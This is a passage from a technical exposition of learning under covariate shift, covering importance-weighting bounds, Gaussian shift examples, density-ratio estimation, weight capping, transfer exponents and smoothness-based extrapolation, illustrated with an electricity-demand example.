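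Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turn this into guarantees. When the weights are at most B, a standard inequality says that the weighted training error of a fixed f differs from R_Q(f) by at most B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. A finer one shows that, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_Q(f) ≤ weighted training error + 2B ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2V ln(1/δ)/n).

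The largest weight now appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n. Suppose B = 1,000, V = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%. The standard inequality bounds the gap by 4.3, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1, while the finer one bounds it by 0.044. For a finite class of functions, one adds the logarithm of its size to ln(1/δ).

For unbounded weights, they assume only that V is finite and that the class has finite pseudo-dimension (a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions). The test error of every function in the class then exceeds its weighted training error by at most a multiple of √V · n^(−3/8), up to logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes about 6.3 times as much data, compared with four times for the usual n^(−1/2) rate. They also prove a lower bound. If the weights are bounded, n is large enough and the class contains a function with loss 1 everywhere, then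 with a fixed positive probability some function's weighted training error differs from its test error by at least √((V − 1)/(4n)). A better proof therefore could not remove the dependence on V, which comes from the method itself.

### When weighting helps

Weighting changes what the learner converges to only if the class does not contain the true function (misspecification). Suppose demand exceeds some base level by x² megawatts at x °C, and the company fits a straight line. Training temperatures are uniform on 0–30 °C and test temperatures on 15–30 °C, so the weight is 2 above 15 °C and 0 below. With unlimited data, ordinary least squares gives the line 30x − 150, which has a root-mean-square error of 67 MW on test days. Weighted least squares gives 45x − 487.5, with an error of 17 MW. The weighted line is much worse on cold days (at 0 °C it is off by 487.5 MW instead of 150), but this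 does not affect the test error because every test day is at least 15 °C.

If the company fits quadratics instead, both methods converge to x². This function is best at every temperature, so it makes no difference which temperatures count most. Weighting is harmful here because it discards the half of the records below 15 °C. If the noise is equally large at all temperatures, discarding them doubles the part of the average squared error on test days that comes from noise.

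In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) discuss whether using a richer class could make weights unnecessary. They answer that a very rich class makes the estimates too variable, so in practice people use cross-validation to choose one that is rich enough but not too rich. Cross-validation scores each candidate class on held-out training examples, so without weights the scores measure error under P and may favour the wrong class for Q. Someone who trains without weights therefore still needs them to choose a model or to report its expected test error.

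Ben-David gives a case where the learner needs information about Q because its class is misspecified. Training inputs fill a cube uniformly, test inputs occupy a region inside it, and the learner has to return a half-space, perhaps because the application requires a simple rule. Many half-spaces have the same error under P, and which of them is best under Q depends on which part of the region has more test inputs, which can't be learned from labelled training data. His solution doesn't use weights. It labels a large set of test inputs using their nearest training examples, then fits a half-space to those labels.

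### Gaussian shifts

Let P be the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and let Q be N(m, 1). The density ratio is w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), which is positive everywhere but has no upper bound unless m = 0. Since the average of exp(tx) under P is exp(t²/2),

V = E_P[exp(2mx − m²)] = exp(2m² − m²) = exp(m²).

If the mean stays at 0 and the variance changes to s², then w(x) = (1/s) exp(x²(1 − 1/s²)/2). The average of w² is an integral whose integrand is proportional to exp(−x²(1/s² − 1/2)). It is finite only if s² is below 2, in which case V = 1/(s√(2 − s²)).

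| Test distribution Q, for P = N(0, 1) | Largest density ratio | Second moment V | Test examples that a million training examples are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 1) | no limit | 2.7 | 370,000 |
| N(2, 1) | no limit | 55 | 18,000 |
| N(3, 1) | no limit | 8,100 | 120 |
| N(0, 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.15 | 870,000 |
| N(0, 1.5) | no limit | 1.15 | 870,000 |
| N(0, 2) or wider | no limit | infinite | the rule gives no number |

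P dominates Q in every row. When V is infinite, the weighted training error still converges to the test error as the sample grows, but no longer at the usual 1/√n rate.

Cortes and colleagues simulated cases on both sides of the threshold. They drew points in the plane from mixtures of two Gaussians and labeled those inside a circle positive. When the training distribution's standard deviation was 0.75 times the test distribution's, V was finite and weighted learning succeeded fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times, V was infinite and the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples.

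They also consider training inputs from N(0, 1) and test inputs from N(0, 100), which have the same centre but very different spreads. The most extreme of n training inputs lies only about √(2 ln n) from the centre, and its weight, the test density divided by the training density, is of order n^0.99. Because this weight grows almost as fast as the sample, a few extreme points retain a large influence on which function the learner picks. In a typical sample of a million, the furthest training input is about 5 from zero, and some 60% of test inputs lie further out.

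For Q = N(3, 1), the second moment is also hard to estimate from a sample. Most of it comes from inputs near 6, because w² times the density of P is proportional to the density of N(6, 1). An input above 6 turns up about once in a billion draws from P. In a typical sample of a million, the average squared weight will therefore be far below 8,100, and someone who estimates V from the sample will think the weighted error is more reliable than it is.

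Small shifts add up across coordinates. If P and Q each have independent coordinates, the density ratio is the product of the one-coordinate ratios, and its second moment V is the product of their second moments. If each of 100 independent standard normal coordinates is shifted by 0.3, V is exp(0.09) ≈ 1.09 for one coordinate and exp(9) ≈ 8,100 for all 100, the same as for a shift of 3 in a single coordinate. Someone guessing whether an input came from P or Q can be right at best 56% of the time from one coordinate, but 93% of the time from all 100.

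### Domination in name only

Suppose a region has probability one in a million under P and one half under Q. P may still dominate Q, but the density ratio averages 500,000 over the region. A training sample of a million examples misses the region with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The sample contains exactly one example from the region with about the same probability. In that case, if the ratio is constant over the region, that example carries about half of the total weight.

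If w is known, the average weight in a sample can at least indicate that the sample missed the region. The weights average 1 under P, but only about one half in a sample with no points from the region.

A density ratio with a small upper bound looks like a cure, but Ben-David and Urner showed in 2012 that it need not be. Their theorem, as Ben-David states it, concerns finite sets of N possible inputs and density ratios of at most 2. For every such set there is a class of VC dimension 1 that always contains a function with zero error under Q and is still hard to learn. No algorithm can guarantee a test error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where ε + δ is below 1/2, if the labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs together number fewer than

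√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N).

With 100 yes-or-no features, N is 2¹⁰⁰. For ε = δ = 0.1 the learner then needs nearly 10¹⁵ examples.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Let P be uniform on N inputs, half labeled 1 and half labeled 0 in no discernible pattern. Let Q be uniform on one of these halves, so that the density ratio is 2 on that half and 0 on the other. One of the two constant functions is then perfect under Q, and the learner only has to find out which half the test inputs come from. It has almost no information about this until a test input coincides with a training input. With s training inputs and t test inputs there are st pairs, each of which coincides with probability 1/N, so the learner needs s and t of order √N before it can expect a match.

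This is consistent with the inequality Q(A) ≤ 2P(A). A classifier with small error under P would also have small error under Q, but finding one in this example means memorising most of the N labels. The learner knows that some simple function works under Q, but no simple function works under P. Ben-David notes that if the class contains a function with zero error under P, the learner needs no test inputs, only a training sample larger than usual by a constant factor.

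*Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) concludes from the theorem that reweighting requires unrealistically large samples in general. To avoid this, Urner and her coauthors assume that class boundaries run through regions with few inputs, so that neighbouring inputs rarely have different labels. They also replace the pointwise ratio with the ratio of probabilities on a fixed collection of sets, which a learner can estimate from finite unlabelled samples under some conditions on the collection. Under these assumptions, Ben-David reports a guarantee for the rule that gives each test input the label of its nearest training example. The part of the bound that depends on the sample size n shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)) in d dimensions, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data when d = 9, and 2¹⁰¹ times as much when d = 100.

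In high dimension, a bound on the density ratio is also a much stronger assumption than it looks. Statisticians who estimate treatment effects make a closely related assumption called strict overlap, which requires each person's probability of treatment, given their characteristics, to lie between some η and 1 − η. If the treated and untreated groups are equally large, the density ratio between them is then at most (1 − η)/η in either direction, or 9 for η = 0.1.

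To see how restrictive this is, let P be a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and let w be at most B. Let Δ be the length of the vector by which the mean of Q differs from that of P, and let z be the coordinate of an input along that vector. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality and the bound on w give

λΔ ≤ ln E_Q[exp(λz)] ≤ ln(B · E_P[exp(λz)]) = ln B + λ²/2.

Choosing λ = √(2 ln B) yields Δ ≤ √(2 ln B), whatever the dimension. The total shift is at most 2.1 standard deviations for B = 9 and 3.7 for B = 1,000. If the shift is spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, each one moves by less than 0.04 standard deviations even for B = 1,000. Anyone who keeps adding independent features while assuming a fixed B is therefore assuming that P and Q are almost identical in nearly all of them. The restriction is milder when features are strongly correlated, because they behave like a smaller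 number of independent ones.

Using fewer features can lower V. Suppose each of the 100 coordinates shifts by 0.3, but the label depends on only one of them. A learner who knows which one can use the density ratio of that coordinate alone, which reduces V from 8,100 to 1.09. But choosing the wrong coordinate can lose the relationship between inputs and labels, as with the square in which only one coordinate determined the label.

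### Estimating the density ratio

In practice w is usually unknown, and the learner must estimate it from unlabelled training and test inputs. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues recommended modelling the ratio directly instead of estimating both densities and dividing, because density estimation is hard in high dimension and dividing by a poor estimate magnifies its errors. Their estimate ŵ is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on test inputs. The method chooses nonnegative coefficients that maximise the average of ln ŵ over the test inputs, subject to ŵ averaging 1 over the training inputs. This brings ŵ·p as close as possible to q in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and the optimisation problem is convex. Their convergence proofs assume that the ratio lies between two positive constants, which excludes every Gaussian shift in the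 table.

*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews two other methods that avoid estimating densities. Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the averages of many features in the weighted training sample agree with those in the test sample. Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error E_P[(g − w)²]/2 over functions g. Because E_P[gw] = E_Q[g], this error equals E_P[g²]/2 − E_Q[g] plus a constant that doesn't depend on g, and the learner can compute both averages without knowing w. Liu and colleagues describe a third method, which trains a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. With equal numbers of both, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c), where c is the classifier's probability that x is a test input.

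None of these methods can make up for missing training inputs, since they can only weight inputs in the sample. Some also hide the warning sign described above, because they force the estimated weights to average 1 over the training sample even when it has missed half of the test distribution.

Errors in the estimated ratio carry over to the predictor. In *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2023) reduce this effect by also estimating the regression function with a flexible method. They fill in the missing test labels with its predictions, then use the weighted training examples to correct the resulting estimate of the test error. The corrected estimate converges to the right value if either the estimated ratio or the estimated regression function does, and its bias depends on the product of their errors. If both errors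 shrink like n^(−0.3), the product shrinks like n^(−0.6), faster than the n^(−0.5) of ordinary sampling error. The method still assumes a bounded density ratio.

### Capping large weights

When a few weights are enormous, a common remedy is to cap each weight w at a threshold τ. For a loss between 0 and 1, capping can only lower the expected weighted error, and by at most the mean of max(w − τ, 0) under P. With P = N(0, 1) and Q = N(3, 1) again, capping at τ = 10,000 reduces the second moment of the weights from about 8,100 to 860, while the weighted error underestimates the test error by at most 3.4 percentage points on average. With a million examples, the bound on the standard error falls from 9 percentage points to 3.

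Another way to flatten the weights, described by Lu and colleagues, is to raise them to a power γ between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian example, w^γ is proportional to the ratio of the N(3γ, 1) density to the training density, so γ = 1/2 amounts to training for N(1.5, 1) instead of N(3, 1). The result is much more stable, since V is only 9.5, but it is fitted to a somewhat different distribution from the test distribution.

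Capping doesn't always help. In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, capping less than the largest 1% of weights made no difference, and capping the largest 1% made the results worse. Grouping weights of similar size and averaging them within each group worked better. Cortes and colleagues expect capping to be less useful when large weights are correct than when they are estimation errors.

Hou and Xia use capping to test a proposed function rather than to find one. They fit a smooth function by weighted least squares with a penalty on roughness (kernel ridge regression), capping the weights at a threshold that may depend on the sample size. They then construct a set of functions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The set consists of all functions whose average squared gap from the fitted one under Q is within some bound. Their theory assumes that the density ratio is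 known and has either bounded moments or tails that fall off exponentially.

In one of their simulations, the training and test distributions are normal distributions truncated at −2 and 2, centred at −1 and 1 respectively, and the true function is |x|. Over 200 repetitions, capping made the error under Q much less variable. Truncation bounds the ratio here, but the bound is in the millions. Liu and colleagues' ratio −ln x, with V = 2, is unbounded but far easier to handle, so how much of Q lies where the ratio is large matters more than whether the ratio is bounded.

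Liu and colleagues estimate an unbounded ratio in three steps. They first compare Q with a mixture that contains a share α of test inputs and 1 − α of training inputs. The resulting relative ratio,

φ = w/(αw + 1 − α),

never exceeds 1/α, so standard methods can estimate it. They then cap the estimate, and finally solve for w. The last step is delicate. With α = 1/2, a ratio of 1,000 corresponds to φ = 1.9980 and a ratio of 10,000 to φ = 1.9998, so an error of 0.002 in φ can change the weight tenfold. Hence the cap, which they raise slowly as the sample grows.

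Their theorem requires a finite moment of w of some order k above 2. The bound on the error of the estimated ratio shrinks like n to the power −(1 − 4/k)·ι/(2ι + 1), where ι is at least 1/2 and measures the smoothness of φ. It therefore shrinks only if k is above 4. For Q = N(0, s²), a moment of order above 2 exists whenever s² is below 2, but one of order above 4 exists only when s² is below 4/3. (The theorem itself assumes a compact set of inputs, so the Gaussian case is only an illustration.)

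They also need many unlabelled inputs. If all moments of w are finite, their weighted regression comes close to the best possible rate for every level of smoothness they consider when there are at least n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled inputs from each distribution, where n is the number of labelled examples. For ι = 1/2, 10,000 labelled examples require 100 million unlabelled inputs from each distribution. Their result also assumes that the true function belongs to the class. They leave the misspecified case open, which is an important gap because weighting helps most when the class is misspecified.

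### Importance weights in neural networks

Large neural networks can often fit every training example, and importance weights then have little effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks of several designs on several datasets with weighted losses. The weights affected the networks early in training, but as long as a network could separate the classes in the training data, the effect faded as training continued. Adding an L2 penalty on the size of the network's parameters, or using batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network), restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

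The explanation is simplest for a linear classifier. With the usual logistic loss, an example classified correctly by a large margin M contributes about exp(−M) to the loss. Giving it a weight of 1,000 changes this to exp(−(M − 6.9)), the same as reducing its margin by 6.9. If the classes are separable, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing all margins without limit, so an offset of 6.9 matters less and less. An L2 penalty keeps the margins finite, so the weights continue to matter. But as Byrd and Lipton object, it is odd to have to tune a penalty on parameters to get the intended weighting of examples.

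*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses the effect mathematically, through the solutions that gradient descent tends towards and their margins. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the results suggest that after a finite number of training steps, the benefit of weights depends on how they change the margin and how well they balance the training and test distributions. Stopping training early therefore preserves some of the weights' influence. The survey also describes importance tempering, an alternative to weighting meant to improve the decision boundary of networks large enough to fit all their training data. Its developers report that it works for such networks.

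These findings agree with the theory for simpler classes. In the straight-line example, the line could not fit every temperature well, so the weights determined which ones it fit best. A network that fits every training example has no such trade-off. Many different networks fit the same examples, though, and they can still disagree on test inputs that are rare in training. If training runs long enough, even correct weights have little influence on which of these networks it produces.

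## Measuring a shift relative to a function class

The largest density ratio B limits how much any predictor's squared error can grow from P to Q, and it is infinite whenever Q puts probability on a set where P puts none. But the density ratio doesn't depend on which errors a learner can make. If the true function and the predictor are both straight lines, their difference is also a straight line, and a line that is close to zero on [−1, 1] can't be very far from zero at 2 or 3. A measure of shift can therefore be limited to differences between functions in the class.

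Write ‖h‖_P for the root-mean-square size √E_P[h²], and ‖h‖_Q for the same under Q. The distribution shift constant of a class F is

Δ = sup ‖f − g‖_Q / ‖f − g‖_P,

the least upper bound of the ratio over all pairs f, g in F. Pairs that agree with probability one under both distributions don't count, and a pair that agrees under P but not under Q makes Δ infinite. Adcock and colleagues define the constant with the largest gap over test inputs in the numerator, so that it depends only on the support of Q, and remark that other norms are possible. Root-mean-square gaps make the link to the density ratio simpler.

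If F contains all functions, Δ is √B. It can't be larger, because the mean square of any gap is at most B times as large under Q as under P. It can't be smaller either. For any b below B, let h be 1 where the density ratio w exceeds b and 0 elsewhere. The mean square of h is then at least b times as large under Q as under P. If P does not dominate Q, some set has positive probability under Q and zero under P, and the function that is 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere makes Δ infinite.

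We can therefore keep Δ finite either by bounding the density ratio and allowing any function, or by restricting the function class and allowing P and Q to be singular. Each approach strengthens an assumption from the earlier sections. Domination alone is not enough for the class of all functions, because the density ratio may be unbounded. The identification condition alone is not enough either. Polynomials of all degrees satisfy it when P is uniform on [−1, 1], but high degrees make the ratio that defines Δ arbitrarily large.

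### Straight lines and polynomials

Suppose every function in the class has the form θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features and θ is a list of coefficients. The gap between two such functions is v·φ(x), where v is the difference between their coefficients. Its mean square under P is vᵀM_P v, where M_P = E_P[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ] is the second-moment matrix. Δ² is then the largest value of vᵀM_Q v / vᵀM_P v. If M_P is invertible, this is the largest eigenvalue of M_P⁻¹M_Q. If M_P is not invertible, some combination of features is always zero under P, such as the difference between the readings of two thermometers that always agree in training. Δ is then infinite unless every such combination is also zero under Q.

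For straight lines, φ(x) = (1, x). Let P be uniform on [−1, 1] and Q uniform on [2, 3]. Under P, x has mean 0 and mean square 1/3, and under Q it has mean 5/2 and mean square 19/3. With semicolons between rows, the matrices are

M_P = (1, 0; 0, 1/3), M_Q = (1, 5/2; 5/2, 19/3), M_P⁻¹M_Q = (1, 5/2; 15/2, 19).

The eigenvalues of the last matrix solve λ² − 20λ + 1/4 = 0, so they are about 19.99 and 0.0125. The squared error of a line therefore grows by a factor of at most 20, even though the two distributions are singular and B is infinite. The error grows most when the gap is proportional to 1 + 7.6x. When the gap is proportional to 1 − 0.395x, which crosses zero near the middle of the test interval, the squared error is 80 times smaller under Q than under P, the largest reduction possible for a line.

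Ordinary noise increases the error less than the worst case does. If the noise has variance σ², least squares on n training examples has an expected excess squared error of about 2σ²/n under P and 20σ²/n under Q, a tenfold increase. Here 2 is the number of coefficients and 20 is the sum of the two eigenvalues. The increase is larger when the test inputs are farther from the training inputs. For test inputs uniform on [10, 11], the largest eigenvalue is about 332.

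The contrast with importance weighting is just as large when P dominates Q. For the shift from N(0, 1) to N(3, 1), weighting reduced a million examples to the equivalent of about 120, but Δ² for straight lines is only 10.9.

The same shift gives a larger Δ² for richer function classes. When the inputs move from [−1, 1] in training to [2, 3] at test time, Δ² is 1 for constants, 20 for lines, about 450 for quadratics and about 11,200 for cubics. Adcock and colleagues show that, for polynomials of degree n and test inputs in [−ω, ω], the constant grows no faster than a multiple of n(ω + √(ω² − 1))ⁿ when the numerator is the largest gap. For ω = 3, this bound is a multiple of about n·5.8ⁿ.

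### The multiplicative bound

A finite Δ gives a guarantee even when the true function f₀ lies outside the class. Adcock and colleagues prove that if the learner returns a function f̂ in F, then for every g in F,

‖f₀ − f̂‖_Q ≤ Δ‖f₀ − f̂‖_P + Δ‖f₀ − g‖_P + ‖f₀ − g‖_Q.

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. ‖f₀ − f̂‖_Q is at most ‖f₀ − g‖_Q + ‖g − f̂‖_Q. Since g and f̂ both belong to F, the second term is at most Δ‖g − f̂‖_P. Applying the inequality again, ‖g − f̂‖_P is at most ‖g − f₀‖_P + ‖f₀ − f̂‖_P, which gives the result.

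The first term on the right is the predictor's error under P, multiplied by Δ. The other two terms measure misspecification, and they are small if a single function g in the class is close to f₀ on both training and test inputs. The learner doesn't need to know g, so we can choose the g that makes the bound smallest. If f₀ belongs to the class, choosing g = f₀ makes both terms zero, and the test error is at most Δ times the error under P.

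In the electricity company example, training temperatures are uniform on 0–30 °C and test temperatures are uniform on 15–45 °C. For straight lines, Δ² is 4.8 and Δ is 2.2. If demand is a straight line in temperature, an error of 50 MW under P implies an error of at most 110 MW under Q, and zero error under P implies zero error under Q. The bound based on Wasserstein distance allowed a test error of up to 3,000 MW even with zero error under P.

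Now suppose demand rises by 100 MW per degree up to 30 °C and stays flat above that. The line that continues upward still has zero error under P. Its root-mean-square error under Q is 612 MW, all of which comes from the last term, ‖f₀ − g‖_Q.

The company can estimate the error under P from held-out records and compute Δ from temperatures alone. But it can't estimate ‖f₀ − g‖_Q from its training data, because that term depends on demand above 30 °C, where it has no records. If the company reports Δ = 2.2 as the full effect of the shift on its error, it is assuming that ‖f₀ − g‖_Q is small.

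Choosing a richer class lowers the misspecification terms and raises Δ. Let P again be uniform on [−1, 1] and Q uniform on [2, 3], with f₀(x) = x + x²/10 and noise of variance 1. The best line under P has a squared error of 0.0009 under P and 0.38 under Q. The error grows by a factor of more than 400, far above the factor of 20 for lines, because the difference between f₀ and the line is not itself a line. Quadratics contain f₀, but noise adds about 450/n to their test error, compared with 20/n for lines. With fewer than about 1,100 training examples, a fitted line therefore predicts better on the test inputs than a fitted quadratic.

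In this example the two classes also have equal error under P at about 1,100 examples, so cross-validation on training data would identify the better class. Cross-validation would not help if the curve bent only beyond x = 1.

### Transfer exponents for classifiers

For classifiers with labels 0 and 1, (f − g)² is 1 where f and g disagree and 0 elsewhere, so Δ² is the largest value of Q(f ≠ g)/P(f ≠ g). This can be infinite even when learning from P works, only more slowly. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, therefore compare each classifier only with the best one in the class and allow a power. Let e_P(h) be the amount by which the error of h under P exceeds the smallest error in the class, and define e_Q(h) in the same way. The class has transfer exponent ρ if some constant C satisfies

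e_Q(h)^ρ ≤ C·e_P(h) for every h in the class.

A smaller exponent means easier transfer. As *Help Me Help You* (2024) notes, a bounded density ratio gives ρ = 1 with C = B. (This assumes that the class contains the best possible classifier.)

Suppose the class consists of thresholds and the true rule labels positive inputs 1 and the rest 0. Let Q be uniform on [−1, 1] and let P have density |x| there. A threshold at a small distance t from zero has error t²/2 under P and t/2 under Q, so ρ = 2. If the true threshold were at 0.5, where training inputs are plentiful, ρ would be 1. The exponent therefore depends on the unknown rule as well as on P and Q. It can fall below 1 when P puts extra probability close to the true threshold, and training inputs are then more informative than test inputs. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer.

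The exponent can also be finite when the supports are disjoint. For example, suppose the training and test inputs are uniform on two spheres centered at the origin with different radii, and the classifiers are half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the origin. Whether an input lies in such a half-space depends only on its direction, so any two classifiers disagree equally often on both spheres, and ρ = C = 1.

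If v is the VC dimension of the class, n training examples give an excess test error of order

(v/n)^(1/((2 − β)ρ)),

up to logarithmic factors, where β runs from 0 for the worst label noise to 1 for the mildest. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that for β below 1 and ρ at least 1, no learner can achieve a better rate for all pairs of distributions with the same exponent, provided v is at least 9. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) describes n^(1/ρ) as an effective sample size. For ρ = 2, a million training examples are worth about as much as a thousand labelled test examples.

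This analysis requires the best classifier in the class under P to be among the best in the class under Q, but it doesn't require the true function to be smooth. A learner can't verify this condition from training labels, just as it can't determine ‖f₀ − g‖_Q from them. If the condition fails, the bound increases by the excess test error of the classifier that is best under P. A learner with some labelled test examples can protect against this by keeping the classifier trained on P if the test labels are consistent with it, and otherwise using one trained on the test labels.

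When the assumption holds, the learner can tell from unlabelled test inputs whether the training sample suffices, without knowing the exponent. It collects every classifier that fits the training sample about as well as the best-fitting one, and measures how often each disagrees with the best-fitting one on the test inputs. If the largest disagreement is below ε/4, the excess test error is at most ε with high probability. The check takes on the order of v/ε unlabelled inputs, up to logarithmic factors. If the disagreement stays large, the learner needs labels from Q. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical, and searching through all well-fitting classifiers is impractical for most large classes.

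### Counting training inputs near each test input

Many learners don't assume a small class, only that nearby inputs have similar labels. Such a learner can predict at x from training labels within some distance r, and its accuracy depends on how many training inputs fall there. Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around x. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, define an earlier transfer exponent γ by the condition

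P(B(x, r)) ≥ C·r^γ·Q(B(x, r)),

for all radii r up to the diameter of the input space, taken here as 1, and all x in a set with probability one under Q.

A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0. If Q is uniform on [−1, 1] and P has density proportional to |x|^γ, the exponent is γ, because training inputs thin out at that rate near zero. If P fills a region of dimension d_P and Q lies on a surface of dimension d_Q inside it, then γ = d_P − d_Q, even though the two distributions are singular. For example, a test distribution on a line inside a square of training inputs has γ = 1. The exponent is infinite if the support of Q extends beyond that of P. It can also be infinite when P dominates Q, for instance if the density of P near zero is proportional to exp(−1/|x|).

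The rate requires Hölder smoothness: the probability of label 1 changes by at most a constant times r^s over a distance r, for some s between 0 and 1. It also involves a number κ that is larger when fewer test inputs have nearly even odds of either label. If Q spreads fairly evenly over a set of dimension d, the excess test error is of order

n^(−(1 + κ)/(2 + (d + γ)/s)).

Increasing γ therefore slows learning in the same way as adding dimensions. With d = 3 and s = κ = 1, the error falls like n^(−2/5) without a shift and like n^(−2/7) for γ = 2, so a million training examples give about the same error as 19,000 examples from the test distribution. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier achieves this rate. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that when sκ is at most d, no learner can improve on it in general, even one that knows P and Q exactly, so unlimited unlabelled data would not improve the rate.

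Their condition has to hold around almost every test input, so one thinly covered spot can determine γ. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, take an average instead:

S_h = E_Q[1/P(B(x, h))].

With n training examples, n·P(B(x, h)) is the expected number of training inputs within h of x, so S_h/n is small when most test inputs have many neighbours. The predictor they study averages the training labels within distance h. If f₀ changes by at most L·r^s over a distance r, never exceeds M in size and has noise of variance at most σ², the expected squared error under Q is at most a constant times

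L²h^(2s) + (M² + σ²)·S_h/n.

The first term comes from averaging over inputs where f₀ differs from its value at x, and the second from having few labels to average. If S_h grows like h^(−a) as h shrinks, with a at least 1, the best choice of h is of order n^(−1/(2s + a)), which gives a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s + a)). For functions on an interval, they show that no estimator has a better worst-case rate over all pairs P and Q with this growth.

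Averaging can improve the guarantee. Let Q be uniform on [0, 1] and let P have density 3x². Then γ = 2, and Pathak and colleagues' comparison of the two measures gives only a ≤ 3. But few test inputs lie near zero. For x above h, the ball around x has probability about 6x²h under P, and integrating the reciprocal over x from h to 1 gives about 1/(6h²). Test inputs below h add a term of the same order, so a = 2. For s = 1, the squared error then falls like n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−2/5), and halving it takes 4 times as much data instead of 5.7 times.

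*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) refines this approach with a "transfer function" that measures how much probability Q gives to regions where P has low density, again for Hölder-smooth functions. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) refines it by considering inputs that lie near a lower-dimensional surface instead of exactly on it.

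| Measure | Condition | Assumption about the true function | Test error with n training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift constant Δ | ‖f − g‖_Q ≤ Δ‖f − g‖_P for all f, g in the class | In the class, or close to one member under both P and Q | At most Δ times the error under P, plus misspecification |
| Transfer exponent ρ of a class | e_Q(h)^ρ ≤ C·e_P(h) for all h in the class | The best classifier under P is also best under Q; no smoothness | (v/n)^(1/((2 − β)ρ)) |
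| Transfer exponent γ of balls | P(B(x, r)) ≥ C·r^γ·Q(B(x, r)) | Hölder-smooth | n^(−(1 + κ)/(2 + (d + γ)/s)) |
| Ball-mass measure S_h | S_h ≤ C·h^(−a) | Hölder-smooth | n^(−2s/(2s + a)), for squared error |

### Classification just outside the support

Both ball-based measures become infinite when Q puts positive probability on inputs at a positive distance from the support of P, because small balls around those inputs contain no training data. An infinite value is appropriate for regression, since smoothness alone bounds the error on those inputs but does not bring it to zero.

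Classification can be easier, because the learner only has to know which label is more likely. Fujikawa, Akimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift*, give an example with P uniform on [−7/8, 7/8] and Q uniform on [−1, 1], where label 1 has probability (1 + x)/2. An eighth of the test inputs lie outside the support of P. At x = 7/8, label 1 has probability 15/16, and if this probability changes by at most 1/2 per unit of distance, it is still at least 7/8 at x = 1. Label 1 is therefore the better prediction everywhere between 7/8 and 1, and by symmetry label 0 is the better prediction between −1 and −7/8.

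Their measure replaces 1/P(B(x, h)) in S_h with the smallest value of 1/P(B(x′, h)) over all points x′ close enough to x for the smoothness condition to guarantee that x′ has the same better label as x. In the example, this measure grows only like 1/h, and a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on P alone has an excess test error of order n^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. Fujikawa and colleagues suggest that their analysis may help explain results on Office-Home, a collection of photographs, clip art and artistic images, where methods trained on one kind of image often do well on another that looks very different.

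How far beyond the support this works depends on how clear-cut the labels are at its edge and how fast the label probabilities can change. In the example, the slope limit guarantees the better label only up to x = 7/4. Training labels can show that the slope is at most 1/2 between −7/8 and 7/8, but we have to assume that this limit also holds outside that interval.

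## Extrapolation from smoothness, monotonicity and analyticity

A limit on the slope of a function is a weak assumption, but it constrains the function at every distance from the training data. Suppose the electricity company knows demand f₀ exactly at every temperature from 0 to 30 °C, and assumes that demand never changes by more than K megawatts per degree. Each training temperature x₀ then restricts demand at any other temperature x:

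f₀(x₀) − K|x − x₀| ≤ f₀(x) ≤ f₀(x₀) + K|x − x₀|.

All these restrictions hold at once, so f₀(x) lies between the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. Above 30 °C, the tightest limits come from 30 °C, the nearest training temperature. At 30 + t °C, f₀ lies within Kt of f₀(30), which gives a band 2Kt wide. With K = 100, the band is 2,000 MW wide at 40 °C. Both edges of the band agree with f₀ on the support and satisfy the slope limit, so either could be the true demand curve, and more records from the same temperatures can't narrow the band.

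Prediction is often easier in gaps inside the range of the data. Suppose the company has no records between 10 and 20 °C, and demand is 3,000 MW at 10 °C and 3,800 MW at 20 °C. The value at 10 °C limits demand at 15 °C to between 2,500 and 3,500 MW, and the value at 20 °C limits it to between 3,300 and 4,300 MW. Demand at 15 °C must therefore lie between 3,300 and 3,500 MW, a range of only 200 MW. The range is narrow because demand rises by 800 MW across the gap, close to the maximum possible rise of 1,000 MW.

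If demand never falls as temperature rises, the lower half of the band above 30 °C is ruled out, leaving the range from f₀(30) to f₀(30) + Kt. Without a slope limit, monotonicity gives no upper limit. Shen and Meinshausen define the "extrapolation uncertainty" of a class of functions as the largest gap, within a given distance of the support, between two members of the class that agree on the support.

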